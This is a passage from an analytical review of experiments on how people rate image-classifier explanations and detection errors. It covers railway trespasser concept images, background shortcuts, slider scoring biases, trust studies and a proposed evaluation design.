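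The two influences are similar in size. Among accepted decisions, the AI's score was 41 points lower with an irrelevant concept than with a precise one. Averaged over the five concept types, its score was also about 41 points lower for rejected decisions than for accepted ones. A score of 45 could therefore come from someone who thinks the label is right but the explanation is nonsense, or from someone who thinks the label is wrong but the explanation is good.

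This becomes a problem if a railway company uses such scores to choose between systems. Imagine that participants accept 90% of the decisions of classifier A, but its concept images are always irrelevant. They accept only 60% of the decisions of classifier B, but its concept images are always precise. Using the averages in the table:

Score for A = 0.9 × 47.4 + 0.1 × 16.4 ≈ 44

Score for B = 0.6 × 88.7 + 0.4 × 36.9 ≈ 68

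B gets a much better average score than A, even though participants reject four times as many of its decisions. The two would tie if participants accepted only 14% of B's decisions. This calculation assumes that people would use the slider in the same way for AIs that are right more or less often than Müller's, and nobody knows whether they would. But it shows that an average score can be very different from the share of decisions that people consider correct.

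The participants followed the instructions, which let them weigh the label and the snippets as they liked. A researcher who wants separate judgments of the label and the reasons could use one slider for each.

The concept image seems to matter less once people have rejected the decision. The difference between precise and irrelevant concepts shrinks from 41 points to about 21, and the differences between precise concepts, generalisations and wrong actions are no longer significant. People who think the label is wrong may stop caring about details of the explanation, but the smaller differences could also arise because scores for rejected decisions were already low and had less room to fall. For each concept type, the score for rejected decisions was between 34% and 45% of the score for accepted ones, so participants may have been taking off a similar proportion for a bad explanation in both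 cases.

Participants rated the AI lowest when they thought it had missed a danger. Averaged over the concept types, they gave it about 26 points when they rejected a "not dangerous" classification and about 31 when they rejected a "dangerous" one. Among the rejected "not dangerous" classifications, only irrelevant concepts scored significantly lower than the others.

Comparisons between the two labels need care because they involve different scenes. Participants presumably accepted "dangerous" mostly for people on or near the tracks, and "not dangerous" mostly for people on platforms. This could explain why an accepted decision with a wrong-relation concept scored 65.9 when the label was "dangerous" but only 48.9 when it was "not dangerous". If someone is standing safely on a platform, snippets of people standing in various places will probably include some who are in danger, which contradicts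 the label "not dangerous", but if someone is walking on the tracks, mixed snippets will include at least a few that fit the label "dangerous".

The cells also contain few trials. Each participant saw every combination of concept type and label six times, so someone who accepted half of these contributed three trials to the accepted cell and three to the rejected one. Two participants never rejected the AI's decision in one of the combinations, and Müller filled the empty cells with the average of the other participants.

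Finally, the columns group the scores by acceptance, not by correctness. Müller has published the data, so another researcher could use a rule to assign the true labels and re-sort the trials by correctness. This would show how people score correct and incorrect decisions, but not whether the explanations helped them tell the two apart.

### How participants described the concepts

The names participants typed for the concepts give some idea of what they noticed. Müller excluded two people who had named what was in the photograph instead of the concept, which suggests that the task was not clear to everyone. For the other 31, Müller counted how often the names included a relation to the tracks, an action, or a surface feature such as clothing. "Person on tracks" contains only a relation, while "person walking on tracks" contains a relation and an action.

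| Concept type | Names with a relation | Names with an action | Names with a surface feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 93.8% | 55.6% | 0.3% |
| Generalisation | 93.8% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| Wrong action | 96.4% | 35.1% | 0.6% |
| Wrong relation | 87.1% | 37.1% | 0.3% |
| Irrelevant | 12.1% | 30.9% | 41.9% |
| All | 76.7% | 39.1% | 8.6% |

Nearly all participants mentioned relations whenever the snippets showed any. This is unusual, since people asked to describe pictures rarely mention where things are. Participants differed much more in how often they mentioned actions, and some hardly ever did.

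Most of the names participants gave to irrelevant concepts would not have helped a developer discover a shortcut. The five snippets for each of these concepts shared a surface feature, such as red clothing or an umbrella, and little else, but only 42% of the names mentioned a surface feature. Some participants just wrote "person" or "man". These participants gave irrelevant concepts very low scores, so they could tell that something was wrong. But a developer would need to know, for example, that the network responds to red clothing in order to fix it.

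Müller counted every name that contained a relation, even if it was the wrong one, so a high percentage in the table doesn't mean that participants understood the concept. When the snippets showed people on, beside and across the tracks, and so had no single relation in common, 87.1% of the names still contained a relation.

Participants also explained their scores, referring to the AI's decision in 74.4% of trials and to the concept in 87.7%, so they mentioned both in at least 62% of trials. This fits the scores themselves, which depended strongly on both the decision and the concept.

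Many comments on the concept were general, especially favourable ones, such as that it fitted perfectly. The most common of the more specific reasons was the relation to the tracks, which appeared in 12.9% of explanations, while actions appeared in 4.5%. In 7.2%, participants commented on how closely the snippets matched the photograph. They usually complained that the match was not close enough, and never that it was too close. In another 4.2%, they commented on how the snippets differed from each other, mostly complaining that there were too many differences. In 6.5%, they discussed how dangerous the snippets looked, for instance saying that they seemed more dangerous than the photograph.

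Some participants objected to details that Müller had not deliberately varied. They rated the AI lower because the photograph showed a man and the snippets included women, children or workers, or because some snippets showed a platform and the photograph didn't. Such details can affect danger, since a track worker, unlike a child, probably knows when the next train is due. But a participant who objects to every difference will rate a network lower whenever it recognises the same danger in a new setting.

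### Why generalisation earned no credit

Müller considers three explanations. One is that participants didn't notice what the people in the snippets were doing. Fewer than 40% of the names mentioned an action, which seems to support this, but a correct generalisation would also leave out the action. Someone who understood that the snippets stood for "being on tracks" would have written the same name as someone who had paid no attention to the actions.

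Wrong-action concepts provide a better test because the action was the same in all five snippets, so a full description should include it. Only 35.1% of the names did. Many participants may have missed the repeated mistake, or noticed it but thought it too unimportant for a short name. Either could help explain why they didn't prefer generalisations to it.

Inattention can't be the whole explanation, however. When participants agreed with the AI, they scored generalisations 11 points lower than precise concepts. They had therefore noticed that something didn't match, though this may sometimes have been the place rather than the action.

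Müller next suggests that participants misunderstood the task. They may have thought that the AI was supposed to find similar pictures, and that more similar pictures meant a better AI. The complaints about imprecise and varied snippets support this explanation. The title of the concept image may also have contributed. If "this is what the AI has seen" appears above pictures of people standing, and the person in the photograph is walking, the obvious conclusion is that the AI saw the photograph wrongly.

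This could also explain why generalisations and wrong actions scored about the same. Raters who compare each snippet with the photograph should prefer generalisations, which include some snippets with the right action, while raters who value consistency should prefer wrong-action concepts, whose snippets all match each other but never show the right action. These preferences might cancel out. Müller's data are compatible with this explanation but don't test it.

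If participants simply misunderstood, better instructions should help. Müller suggests telling people that networks can learn their training pictures too exactly and then fail on new ones. In *When more precision is worse*, participants were warned that overly similar snippets can be a bad sign, and they still didn't reward variation. That experiment varied the background instead of only the person's behaviour, so it doesn't show whether a warning would work for actions, but it makes it seem less likely that instructions could easily fix the problem.

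The remaining explanation is that the precise concepts already varied enough. Their snippets showed different people in different clothes, at different places and times of day. Participants may have liked this much variation and disliked any more. In that case they would also have disliked five near-copies of the photograph, with every person lifting the same foot. Müller included no such concepts, so this idea remains untested. In a later conference talk on the same results, *The Trade-off Between Precision and Robustness in Explainable AI*, Müller suggests that people expect AI systems to be "maximally precise". The experiment doesn't fully support this, because the concepts participants preferred were the most precise on offer but far from the most precise possible.

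Of the three explanations, misunderstanding of the task fits the evidence best, probably together with some inattention to actions. But all three depend on the assumption that participants should have given generalisations a high score, which is debatable. A person's action can affect the danger, as *When more precision is worse* concedes. Someone walking briskly across the tracks will be gone in a few seconds, while someone standing there may not be. The train drivers interviewed by Müller and Schmidt routinely paid attention to people's actions and body language. On this view, a participant who took off some points because the snippets mixed walking with standing was reasonable.

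The experiment also can't show whether people ever distinguish variation from a systematic mistake. Müller compared the two only for the less important feature. For the relation to the tracks, the snippets either matched the photograph or varied, but they never all showed the same wrong relation, such as five people beside the tracks when the person in the photograph was on them. Participants paid close attention to relations, so they might well have noticed that mistake and judged it more harshly than variation.

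A real network that can distinguish walking from standing but gives the difference no weight in its danger score could produce the same mixed snippets as a network that can't distinguish them. Both would treat a walking and a standing person alike in scoring danger, and whether that is a strength or a weakness depends on how often it leads to a wrong label. Müller's simulated AI had no such error rate because Müller had assigned the labels in advance. A developer could measure the rate for a real classifier by running it on new photographs of people walking and standing on tracks.

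## A second railway experiment on repeated backgrounds

Whether someone is walking or standing on the tracks can affect the danger, but a network may rely on the building behind them, which usually doesn't affect it. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) tested whether people rate an AI lower when its concept images suggest that it relies on the background.

### How reliance on the background shows up in concept images

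Müller and Klausing distinguish two forms of the flaw. An overfitted network uses the background in addition to the features that matter, while a network that has learned a shortcut uses the background instead. In their experiment, the features that mattered were the person's distance from the tracks, direction, and action.

The concept images followed a simple rule. Any feature the AI used stayed the same in all of them, and any feature it ignored varied at random. Suppose the classified image shows a man two steps from the tracks, walking towards them, with a brick signal box behind him:

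| Network | Features it uses | Concept images |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Distance, direction, action | People two steps from the tracks, walking towards them, in different places |
| Overfitted | Distance, direction, action, background | People two steps from the tracks, walking towards them, all in front of the signal box |
| Shortcut | Background | People at various distances, facing various ways and doing various things, all in front of the signal box |

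The overfitted network's concept images match the photograph best, although the sound network is better. A rater who judges only by how closely the images match will choose the wrong network.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define the two problems differently, by which tests a network fails. An overfitted network does well on its training pictures but badly on new pictures of the same kind. A network with a shortcut does well on both and fails only when the pictures change systematically. In their toy example, a network learned to tell stars from moons by their position in the picture. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the stars and moons swapped places, it did no better than guessing. By these definitions, a network that uses the signal box as well as the man's position could have either problem, depending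 on whether the box is also associated with danger in the test pictures.

Developers usually test a network on pictures they randomly held back from training, which exposes overfitting in this second sense but not shortcuts. An explanation that exposed shortcuts would therefore give them information that this test doesn't.

A repeated background is only a warning sign if the picture collection is varied. If 10% of the pictures came from one yard and the network ignored the background, all five snippets would show that yard only once in 100,000 times (0.1⁵). If 90% came from there, they would all show it 59% of the time (0.9⁵). This could happen with real railway pictures, since one of the collections used in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* consists of scenes of people in a shunting yard.

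Networks still rely on backgrounds in 2026. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, used pictures of waterbirds and landbirds against either water or land. When they trained a standard network only on birds with the matching background, it classified 68.4% of the test pictures correctly, but only 33.4% for its worst combination of bird and background. Large general-purpose models, tested without further training, had similar trouble. CLIP scored 60.0% overall and 31.5% on its worst combination. Qwen3-VL did better, at 86.5% and 70.6%, but still had a clear gap even with a prompt to ignore the background. Roder and Schweighofer propose cutting out the birds and pasting them onto other backgrounds during training, which raised the standard network's overall accuracy to 95.1%.

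### The scores for kept and varied features

Müller and Klausing showed 59 people 128 trials each. A simulated AI labelled pictures of railway trespassers "dangerous" or "not dangerous" and explained each label with five concept images, but no highlighted image. Each of the four features was either kept or varied, giving 16 combinations with an average of eight trials each. When the AI supposedly relied on the background, every concept image had exactly the same background.

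The warning about overly similar concept images came in an instruction video, which gave an example and explained that such an AI may fail in new situations. Participants then scored the AI's performance as follows:

| Feature | Score when kept | Score when varied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 60.1 | 48.5 | 11.6 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 | 8.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 | 6.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 | 1.4 |

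For the first three features, participants sensibly gave the AI more points for keeping what matters, and the most for keeping the distance. For the background, they gave slightly more points when it was repeated, although they should have given more when it varied. This difference was not statistically significant (p = .100).

Müller and Klausing were looking for a preference for varied backgrounds. A non-significant result doesn't rule one out, but the p value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 3 points in favour of repetition to about 0.3 points in favour of variation. Participants may have slightly preferred repeated backgrounds, and they are unlikely to have preferred varied ones by more than a fraction of a point on average.

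The averages also give rough estimates for the three networks in the first table, if the effects of the four features can be added together. The sound network would score about 67 points, the overfitted one 68 and the one with the shortcut 42. Participants would have marked the shortcut network down heavily for ignoring distance, direction and action, but not for using the background. The overfitted network is more worrying, because it would score as well as the sound one.

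### When a repeated background earned points

The effect of a repeated background depended on whether the person's distance from the tracks varied. When the concept images kept all three relevant features, participants scored repeated and varied backgrounds about the same. But when the distance varied, a repeated background raised the score. Participants gave the AI some credit for recognising the scenery when it seemed to have missed how close the person was to the tracks. They should have done the opposite, because a network that ignores distance and relies on scenery is more likely to fail somewhere new.

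Müller and Klausing suggest two reasons. Participants may have wanted at least something in the concept images to match the photograph, or they may have read the images as they would an explanation from another person. Someone who wants to point out a difference in distance should keep everything else the same, so participants might have taken a constant background as a sign of a clear explanation. Müller and Klausing call this second idea highly speculative, but they did find that the AI lost more points for varying the direction when the background stayed the same.

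If people want something to match, a repeated background should soften their reaction to a mismatch elsewhere. If a repeated background instead makes other differences easier to see, it should make their reaction harsher. Neither idea explains both results, because the result for distance fits only the first and the result for direction fits only the second.

Forty of the 59 participants (67.8%) showed no preference of five points or more in either direction. Of the rest, 14 (23.7%) preferred repeated backgrounds by at least that much and five (8.5%) preferred varied ones.

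Even those five may not have understood the warning, because their apparent preference could be due to chance. If a person's scores varied from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 20 points, for reasons unrelated to the four features, the difference between that person's averages for 64 repeated and 64 varied backgrounds would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. Around 8% of people with no real preference would then seem to prefer variation by five points or more, which is about the share that Müller and Klausing found. The 20 points are an assumption, but with that much noise, chance would be unlikely to produce the 14 people with the opposite preference.

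### Did people miss the flaw?

Müller and Klausing conclude that people may not recognise when an AI relies on irrelevant features. Their preferred explanation is substitution, in which people asked about a property that is hard to assess may instead judge one that comes to mind more easily, without noticing. Kahneman (2002) attributes many errors in intuitive judgement to substitution in his Nobel Prize lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*.

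In the railway experiment, judging whether the AI uses the features it should and ignores the others is harder than judging which features matter for danger. A person who answers the easier question instead will object when the distance varies, because distance matters for danger, and will ignore the background, because it doesn't. This would explain why the differences in the table shrink as the features become less relevant, and why the difference for the background is close to zero.

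This doesn't explain why a repeated background earned points when the distance varied, because someone who ignored the background would have scored both versions the same. Participants may have been answering another easy question, which is how much the concept images resembled the photograph. Kahneman lists similarity among the properties people register automatically. But if participants judged only similarity, a repeated background would have earned points in every trial, even when all the relevant features matched. It seems most likely that people look for similarity, give more weight to the features they consider important, and fall back on the background when an important feature doesn't match.

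Müller and Klausing also point to earlier evidence of substitution. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, participants scored the person detector lower for missing people in danger, although they had been told in a video that the detector could not judge risk. This evidence is ambiguous, because a participant could understand the AI's task and still think it worse to miss someone on the tracks than someone on a platform.

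Another possibility is that participants noticed the repeated backgrounds and didn't mind them. An overfitted network in this experiment still used distance, direction and action, so participants may have thought that using the background as well did no harm. Some may even have considered it useful. Surroundings can be relevant to danger, and the train drivers Müller and Schmidt interviewed cared a great deal about whether a person was on a platform.

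Repeating the backgrounds raised participants' scores, so at least some of them must have noticed the backgrounds. It is therefore unlikely that participants simply overlooked the evidence. Many probably saw that the background was the same but didn't conclude that the network depended on it.

In other settings, people do understand that similar examples are weaker evidence for a general rule. In *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*, Hayes, Navarro and colleagues (2019) told 184 people that three kinds of animal shared a biological property, and asked how likely it was that a whole group, such as all mammals, had it. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.08 after varied examples such as dogs, rats and whales, but 4.48 after similar ones such as rabbits, raccoons and squirrels.

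The difference was larger when participants believed someone had chosen the examples to illustrate which animals have the property, and smaller when they believed a student had found them by opening a book at random. Hayes and colleagues explain why with the example of a substance found in dogs and wolves. Suppose someone drew these two at random from a list of all the animals that produce it. If only the 36 canine species produce it, the chance of drawing this pair in this order is 1/36 × 1/35. If all 5,000 mammal species do, the chance is 1/5,000 × 1/4,999, which is almost 20,000 times smaller. The pair is therefore strong evidence that only canines produce the substance. But if someone picked two animals without regard to the substance and then found that both produce it, the result fits both possibilities equally well.

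Concept images are like the examples drawn from the list, because the software selects them for the way they activate the network. A viewer who understands this has good reason to be suspicious of five identical signal boxes, but one who thinks of the images as a handful of similar pictures may attribute the repetition to chance. The participants had heard that too much similarity can be bad, but they may not have made this connection while scoring.

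Hayes and colleagues also asked directly how far a property extends, whereas with a performance score people must decide for themselves what counts. A more direct question might help with concept images too. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) asked six people to pick out the irrelevant concepts of real models, and used their choices to make the models rely less on backgrounds.

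The flaw would probably be harder to spot in a real railway classifier than in Müller and Klausing's experiment, because the same scene would rarely appear five times. The images might instead all come from the countryside or all show sunny weather, and a rater would have to notice this among many other similarities and differences. It is less clear how experts would do. The participants were novices, and AI developers are more likely to know what overfitting looks like. Railway experts know more about danger, but that knowledge could tempt them even more to answer the easier question.

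A better test would ask people to predict what the AI will do. After seeing five people in front of the same signal box, they could say whether the AI would still call the man "dangerous" if he were walking towards the tracks in front of a hedge. Someone who has understood the concept images should doubt that it would, whatever score they give the AI. With a real network, researchers could check the prediction by pasting the man into the other scene, much as Roder and Schweighofer did with birds.

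## What a score from 0 to 100 measures

A low score for a "dangerous" label is hard to interpret, because the rater may have disagreed with the label, disliked the AI's reasons, or both. Person detection is easier to judge because anyone who compares a photograph with a marked copy can see whether the AI has found everyone. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller used this task with the same slider and question ("How well has the AI done its job?"). Raters had little room to disagree about what counted as an error, so their scores show what else they take into account.

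Each of the three experiments had 33 new participants, who worked through 48 sequences of ten still images showing people near railway tracks. Müller put a soft red ellipse over every person the simulated AI had supposedly detected. Participants scored the ten images one by one, watched the sequence again, scored it as a whole, and explained that score in writing. Müller had told them in a video that the AI only had to detect people and could not judge danger.

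The first experiment compared perfect detection with two kinds of miss. A miss was plausible if the person was small, faint, partly hidden or in an unusual posture, and implausible if the person was clearly visible. The second experiment replaced the implausible misses with false alarms, and the third replaced the false alarms with sequences that contained both a plausible miss and a false alarm.

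| Experiment | What the AI did | Sequence scored as a whole | Average of the ten images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perfect detection | 95.0 | 95.4 |
| 1 | Plausible miss | 66.2 | 74.5 |
| 1 | Implausible miss | 53.9 | 69.0 |
| 2 | Perfect detection | 95.1 | 95.5 |
| 2 | Plausible miss | 65.3 | 76.1 |
| 2 | False alarm | 78.8 | 84.3 |
| 3 | Perfect detection | 95.8 | 96.1 |
| 3 | Plausible miss | 71.5 | 78.7 |
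| 3 | Plausible miss and false alarm | 65.1 | 73.5 |

### The same error in a different place

In the first experiment, missing someone who was hard to see cost the AI almost 29 points, and missing someone obvious cost only another 12. Where the missed person was made a bigger difference than either. These are the whole-sequence scores for plausible misses:

| Position of the missed person | Under 40 metres away | 40 to 80 metres | Over 80 metres |
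|---|---|---|---|
| In the train's path | 36.3 | 56.9 | 62.3 |
| Outside the train's path | 68.6 | 76.5 | 81.9 |

The AI made the same kind of error in all six cells, but the scores differ by up to 45.6 points. A detector tested mostly on station platforms would therefore get a much better score than the same detector tested on people crossing the tracks, even if it missed the same share of people in both places.

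The AI also scored higher on plausible misses when the person was harder to see (about 70) than when the person was fairly easy to see (56.4). But visibility is hard to separate from danger in these sequences. A tiny figure is usually far away, so the train may still have time to brake, and participants who seemed to forgive a difficult detection may have been reacting to the lower risk. When the person was right in front of the train, the AI even scored lower if the person was hidden (36.3) than if they were obvious (44.9). Müller did not test this difference, and participants varied widely, but the difference doesn't fit the idea that raters mainly judge how hard the detection was.

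The plausibility of a miss is also confounded with its timing. People often looked tiny at the start of a sequence and larger later. In a plausible miss, the AI typically took a little longer to detect someone, while in an implausible miss it often lost a person it had already marked. Some participants complained about such losses in their explanations.

The scores didn't depend closely on the number of errors either. Averaged over both kinds of miss, the AI's score was 68.9 when it missed someone in two of the ten images and 55.5 when it missed someone in three. Beyond three, the number of misses no longer affected the score, which was 57.8 when the AI missed someone in all ten.

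### False alarms and combined errors

A false alarm was a red ellipse on an object such as a safety vest, a poster of a person or a piece of railway equipment. It lowered the AI's score about half as much as a miss did. Part of this difference is due to position, because only two of the 48 sequences had a falsely marked object in the train's path. When Müller compared only errors outside the path, misses scored lower than false alarms at close range (68.5 against 77.8) but not further away. The experiment provides almost no evidence about false alarms on the track, which are the most likely to make a train brake for no reason.

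The third experiment shows that two errors together lower a score by less than the sum of their separate effects. A false alarm on its own lowered the score by 16.3 points in the second experiment, but adding one to a miss lowered it by only 6.4. Participants didn't take off a fixed percentage for each error either, because the combined errors would then have scored about 59 instead of 65.1. A score therefore can't be converted into a number of errors.

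Müller also tested whether a miss gets a different score depending on what other errors the AI makes during the experiment, and found no evidence that it does. The averages leave some doubt, because the same plausible misses were used in all three experiments but scored 71.5 in the third, where the AI's other errors were worse, and 65.3 in the second, where they were milder. Judging by the published standard deviations, this difference of 6.2 points has a standard error of about 2.7, so it would be a little surprising if it were only due to chance. But it is one of several comparisons that could be picked out afterwards, and the experiments had different participants, so it is only a hint that raters grade errors relative to each other.

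### Raters start at the maximum and subtract

Many participants treated the top of the scale as "everything is okay" and took points off for errors. The scores were therefore informative only about bad performance. A sequence with perfect detection scored 95.0 when it showed one person and 95.7 when it showed eight or more, although finding eight people is harder. In their written explanations, participants praised the AI for marking people they could barely see themselves, but the scores don't reflect this because there was hardly any room above 95.

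Suppose one detector finds everyone in bright sunshine and another finds everyone in fog. Both would score about 95, so a railway company could not tell from the scores which one works better in bad weather. Müller suggests putting zero in the middle of the scale, so that raters can add points as well as subtract them, or using separate scales for strengths and weaknesses.

The same habit could have affected the scores for concept images. A rater who starts at 100 and subtracts points for every snippet that doesn't match the photograph gives a generalisation no credit for its flexibility.

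### One score for ten images, or ten scores

In the first experiment, plausible misses scored 66.2 when participants rated the whole sequence and 74.5 when Müller averaged their ratings of the ten images. If the pass mark were 70, the AI would fail by the first method and pass by the second, even though the participants and the errors were the same. Implausible misses scored lower than plausible ones by both methods, but the gap was 12.3 points by the first and only 5.5 by the second.

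Averaging gives each image the same weight. If a person is missing from three images that score 40 each, and the other seven score 95, the average is 78.5. Someone who gives a single score for the sequence can give the three bad images more weight, and participants apparently did so in every condition that contained errors. But they always rated the single images first, so they had already scored every error before they rated the sequence. Müller's data can't show how much this order contributed to the extra weight.

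Neither method is better in every respect. An automatic train would decide whether to brake based on several images, so a brief lapse by the AI may do no harm and arguably shouldn't ruin the score for a whole sequence. Rating single images also reveals the conditions in which the AI fails, but it takes ten times as many ratings. If an auditor can collect only one score per sequence, these results suggest that the score will at least not be too lenient.

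### Explanations, memory and the final estimate

Each of these scores refers to something the rater has just seen. Many other studies ask for one overall estimate at the end, which depends on what people remember and what they think of the AI's reasons.

In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) had 60 students review 40 pictures that a simulated AI had labelled "cat" or "dog". For half of the students, 95% of the labels were right, and for the others, 70% were. One third of the students saw no explanation, one third saw boxes over distinguishing features such as ears and snouts, and the rest saw boxes over the background or a patch of fur. The students then looked at 50 new pictures without labels and predicted whether the AI would classify each one correctly. Finally, they estimated the AI's accuracy as a percentage.

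Students who had seen boxes in odd places predicted fewer correct classifications than either of the other groups. Their percentage estimates were also significantly lower than those of the group without explanations. Anyone can tell a cat from a dog, so these students could easily see which labels were wrong, and the boxes must have changed what they concluded from the same record. Boxes in sensible places did not raise the estimates above those of students who saw no boxes.

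This may be reasonable. An AI that recognises dogs by the grass behind them is likely to fail on a picture of a dog indoors, so it makes sense to expect more errors on new pictures than on the old ones. It would be a mistake only if the students thought that the AI had made more errors than they had seen. Neither measure can show whether they thought this, because the first was about new pictures and the second was about the system's accuracy on unspecified pictures. The groups were also small, with about ten students for each combination of accuracy and explanation.

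Estimates can also change even when the AI does not. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) asked 107 people to check a simulated face detector over three rounds of 30 images. The detector was right 80% of the time in every round, but participants rated it as less accurate after the third round than after the first. In two similar experiments with a program that sorted textbook passages by subject, the estimates rose over time, although the program's accuracy also stayed the same. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that the face detector's errors lowered the estimates more because they were so obvious.

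The last thing people see can also matter a lot. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) gave 364 people the role of a military operator looking for security risks or a moderator protecting children on social media. Each person saw 14 classified images. Most people saw exactly one misclassified image, which was always a false alarm. The error came first, last or at a random point, and an earlier group of 117 raters had judged it either severe or mild.

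Participants then rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5. Trust averaged 2.72 when the last image was a severe error and 3.35 when it was a mild one, although the AI had classified 13 of 14 images correctly in both cases. One participant wrote: "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Individual groups differed significantly only in the military role. When participants who saw no error were excluded, severity and timing each still had an effect, but the evidence that a late, severe error does extra damage to trust was weaker (p = .08).

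Trust isn't the same as a performance score. Müller's participants also rated each sequence separately and in random order, which protects their scores from this particular problem. But if an auditor asks for only one verdict after a demonstration, a company could improve that verdict by saving its best examples for the end.

People trained in machine learning still look beyond the number of errors. In *More Than Accuracy*, Heuer and Breiter (2020) interviewed ten students and five engineers who had reviewed three networks with accuracies of 51%, 65% and 83%. The participants considered both how many errors there were and how bad each one was. They found it more acceptable to mistake a cat for a dog than for an aeroplane.

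### A better rating with worse decisions

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found that a high score doesn't mean people will make good decisions with the AI's help. Their participants looked at photographs of meals and decided whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, recommended an answer and explained it with either four pictures of similar meals, much like a concept image, or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. Sixty-five people used both kinds of explanation.

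| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Right answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Participants trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients, but they also accepted its wrong answers more often. A company that chose the explanation by these ratings would have chosen the one that led to more over-reliance. Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment with almost the same set-up and found the same pattern.

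The ratings also depended on the task. In another experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and only had to predict the AI's estimate. They trusted the AI more when it showed similar meals (3.55 against 3.40), and they predicted equally well with both kinds of explanation. A prediction test, such as asking whether a network would still call a man "dangerous" in front of a different background, can show whether a rater has understood the network, but not whether that rater will make better decisions with it.

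Asking people for their reasons may change their ratings too. When 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar meals, the opposite of the main result. Buçinca and colleagues suspect talking made them think harder about the explanations. Müller's participants had to justify every sequence score in writing, so they may have been more careful than ordinary users.

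In its review of earlier studies, *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) notes that how explainable people find a system is closely related to their trust in it but only modestly related to their accuracy on the task.

### Why the averages cannot show discrimination

Müller's first experiment has true answers, and perfect sequences scored 28.8 points more than plausible misses. It is tempting to treat this gap as a measure of how well people tell right from wrong, but the published averages and standard deviations can't provide one. Imagine two raters:

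| | Scores for correct decisions | Scores for wrong decisions | Average for wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | Always 95 | Always 66 | 66 |
| Rater B | Always 95 | 100 half of the time, 32 half of the time | 66 |

Raters A and B have the same averages, but in a random pair of one correct and one wrong decision, A always gives the correct one more points, while B does so only half the time. The proportion of pairs in which the correct decision gets more points, counting ties as half, is called the area under the ROC curve. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination, and calculating it requires the score from every trial.

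The published standard deviations don't help, because they describe how much the participants' averages differ. The figure of 13.6 for plausible misses would be zero if all 33 participants were like rater B, however much each participant's scores varied from one sequence to the next. Averaging also hides most of this variation. If a participant's scores vary by 20 points from trial to trial, the average of 16 trials varies by only 5. Dividing the 28.8-point gap by the published spread gives about 2.8. This would be a high value for d′, but it can't be interpreted as d′ because the published spread leaves out most of the variation between trials.

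People's scores can be perfectly calibrated on average even if they can't tell an AI's correct decisions from its errors. For example, someone who knows that the AI is right 70% of the time can score every decision at 70.

Müller has published the individual ratings, so anyone could calculate the area under the curve for person detection. It would probably be high, but that would mainly show that people can see an unmarked person when the original photograph is beside the marked one. Buçinca and colleagues sorted participants' answers by whether the AI was right, so their percentages allow a rough comparison. Discrimination (d′) is about 1.1 with similar meals and 0.8 with lists of ingredients, and the tendency to accept is stronger with the lists.

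### A better procedure

A researcher testing whether explanations help people spot wrong labels should start with photographs whose true labels are settled before anyone sees the AI's labels. Raters of railway scenes also need to know the rule behind the true labels, or they may reject a label only because they define danger differently. The AI's labels and explanations should come from a real classifier, and enough of those labels must be wrong to estimate how often each rater accepts a wrong one. The standard error of that estimate can be up to 16 percentage points with ten wrong labels and up to 8 with 40.

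Raters should then see the explanation, judge the label by clicking "correct" or "incorrect", and say how sure they are. A rater who is 90% sure that a label is correct and one who is 55% sure both click the same button, but their confidence ratings let the researcher rank each rater's decisions from "surely wrong" to "surely correct". The researcher can then compare strict and lenient raters regardless of how sure each one needs to be before clicking "correct".

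The reasons need a scale of their own. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK the output of a real skin cancer classifier, with a saliency map, for 15 cases each. After every case, participants moved three sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy. The three ratings were almost interchangeable, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93, so adding sliders isn't enough unless the questions are about visibly different things. Nourani and colleagues asked one question about the label and another about how well the highlighted areas explained it. The students rated the sensible boxes as better explanations. The AI's accuracy had no clear effect on this rating, although some influence is possible (p = .08).

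A separate control group should judge the same decisions without an explanation. If everyone judged each label both before and after seeing the explanation, the first answer could change the second. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people made better final decisions if they had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. A third group could see highlights in random places, because random highlights also raised accuracy in the hotel review experiment.

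All groups should see the same photographs. Ventura and colleagues divided their cases into five sets, and the set people saw explained about 33% of the variation in how far off their estimates of the AI's accuracy were. What the researchers had told them about the AI beforehand explained only another 3%. Part of the difference between sets arises because the same guess of 70% is further off for a set in which the AI did badly. But if groups saw different sets, a difference between the pictures could easily be mistaken for an effect of the explanation. The analysis should therefore use the individual trials and allow for differences between photographs as well as between raters.

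A railway company may still want a measure that counts missing someone on the tracks as worse than missing someone on a platform. It can count the errors of each kind and multiply them by weights it chooses in advance. The weights are then the same for every system and others can criticize them, whereas raters using a slider each decide privately how many points to deduct for a missed person.

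## Experiments on highlighted images from real classifiers

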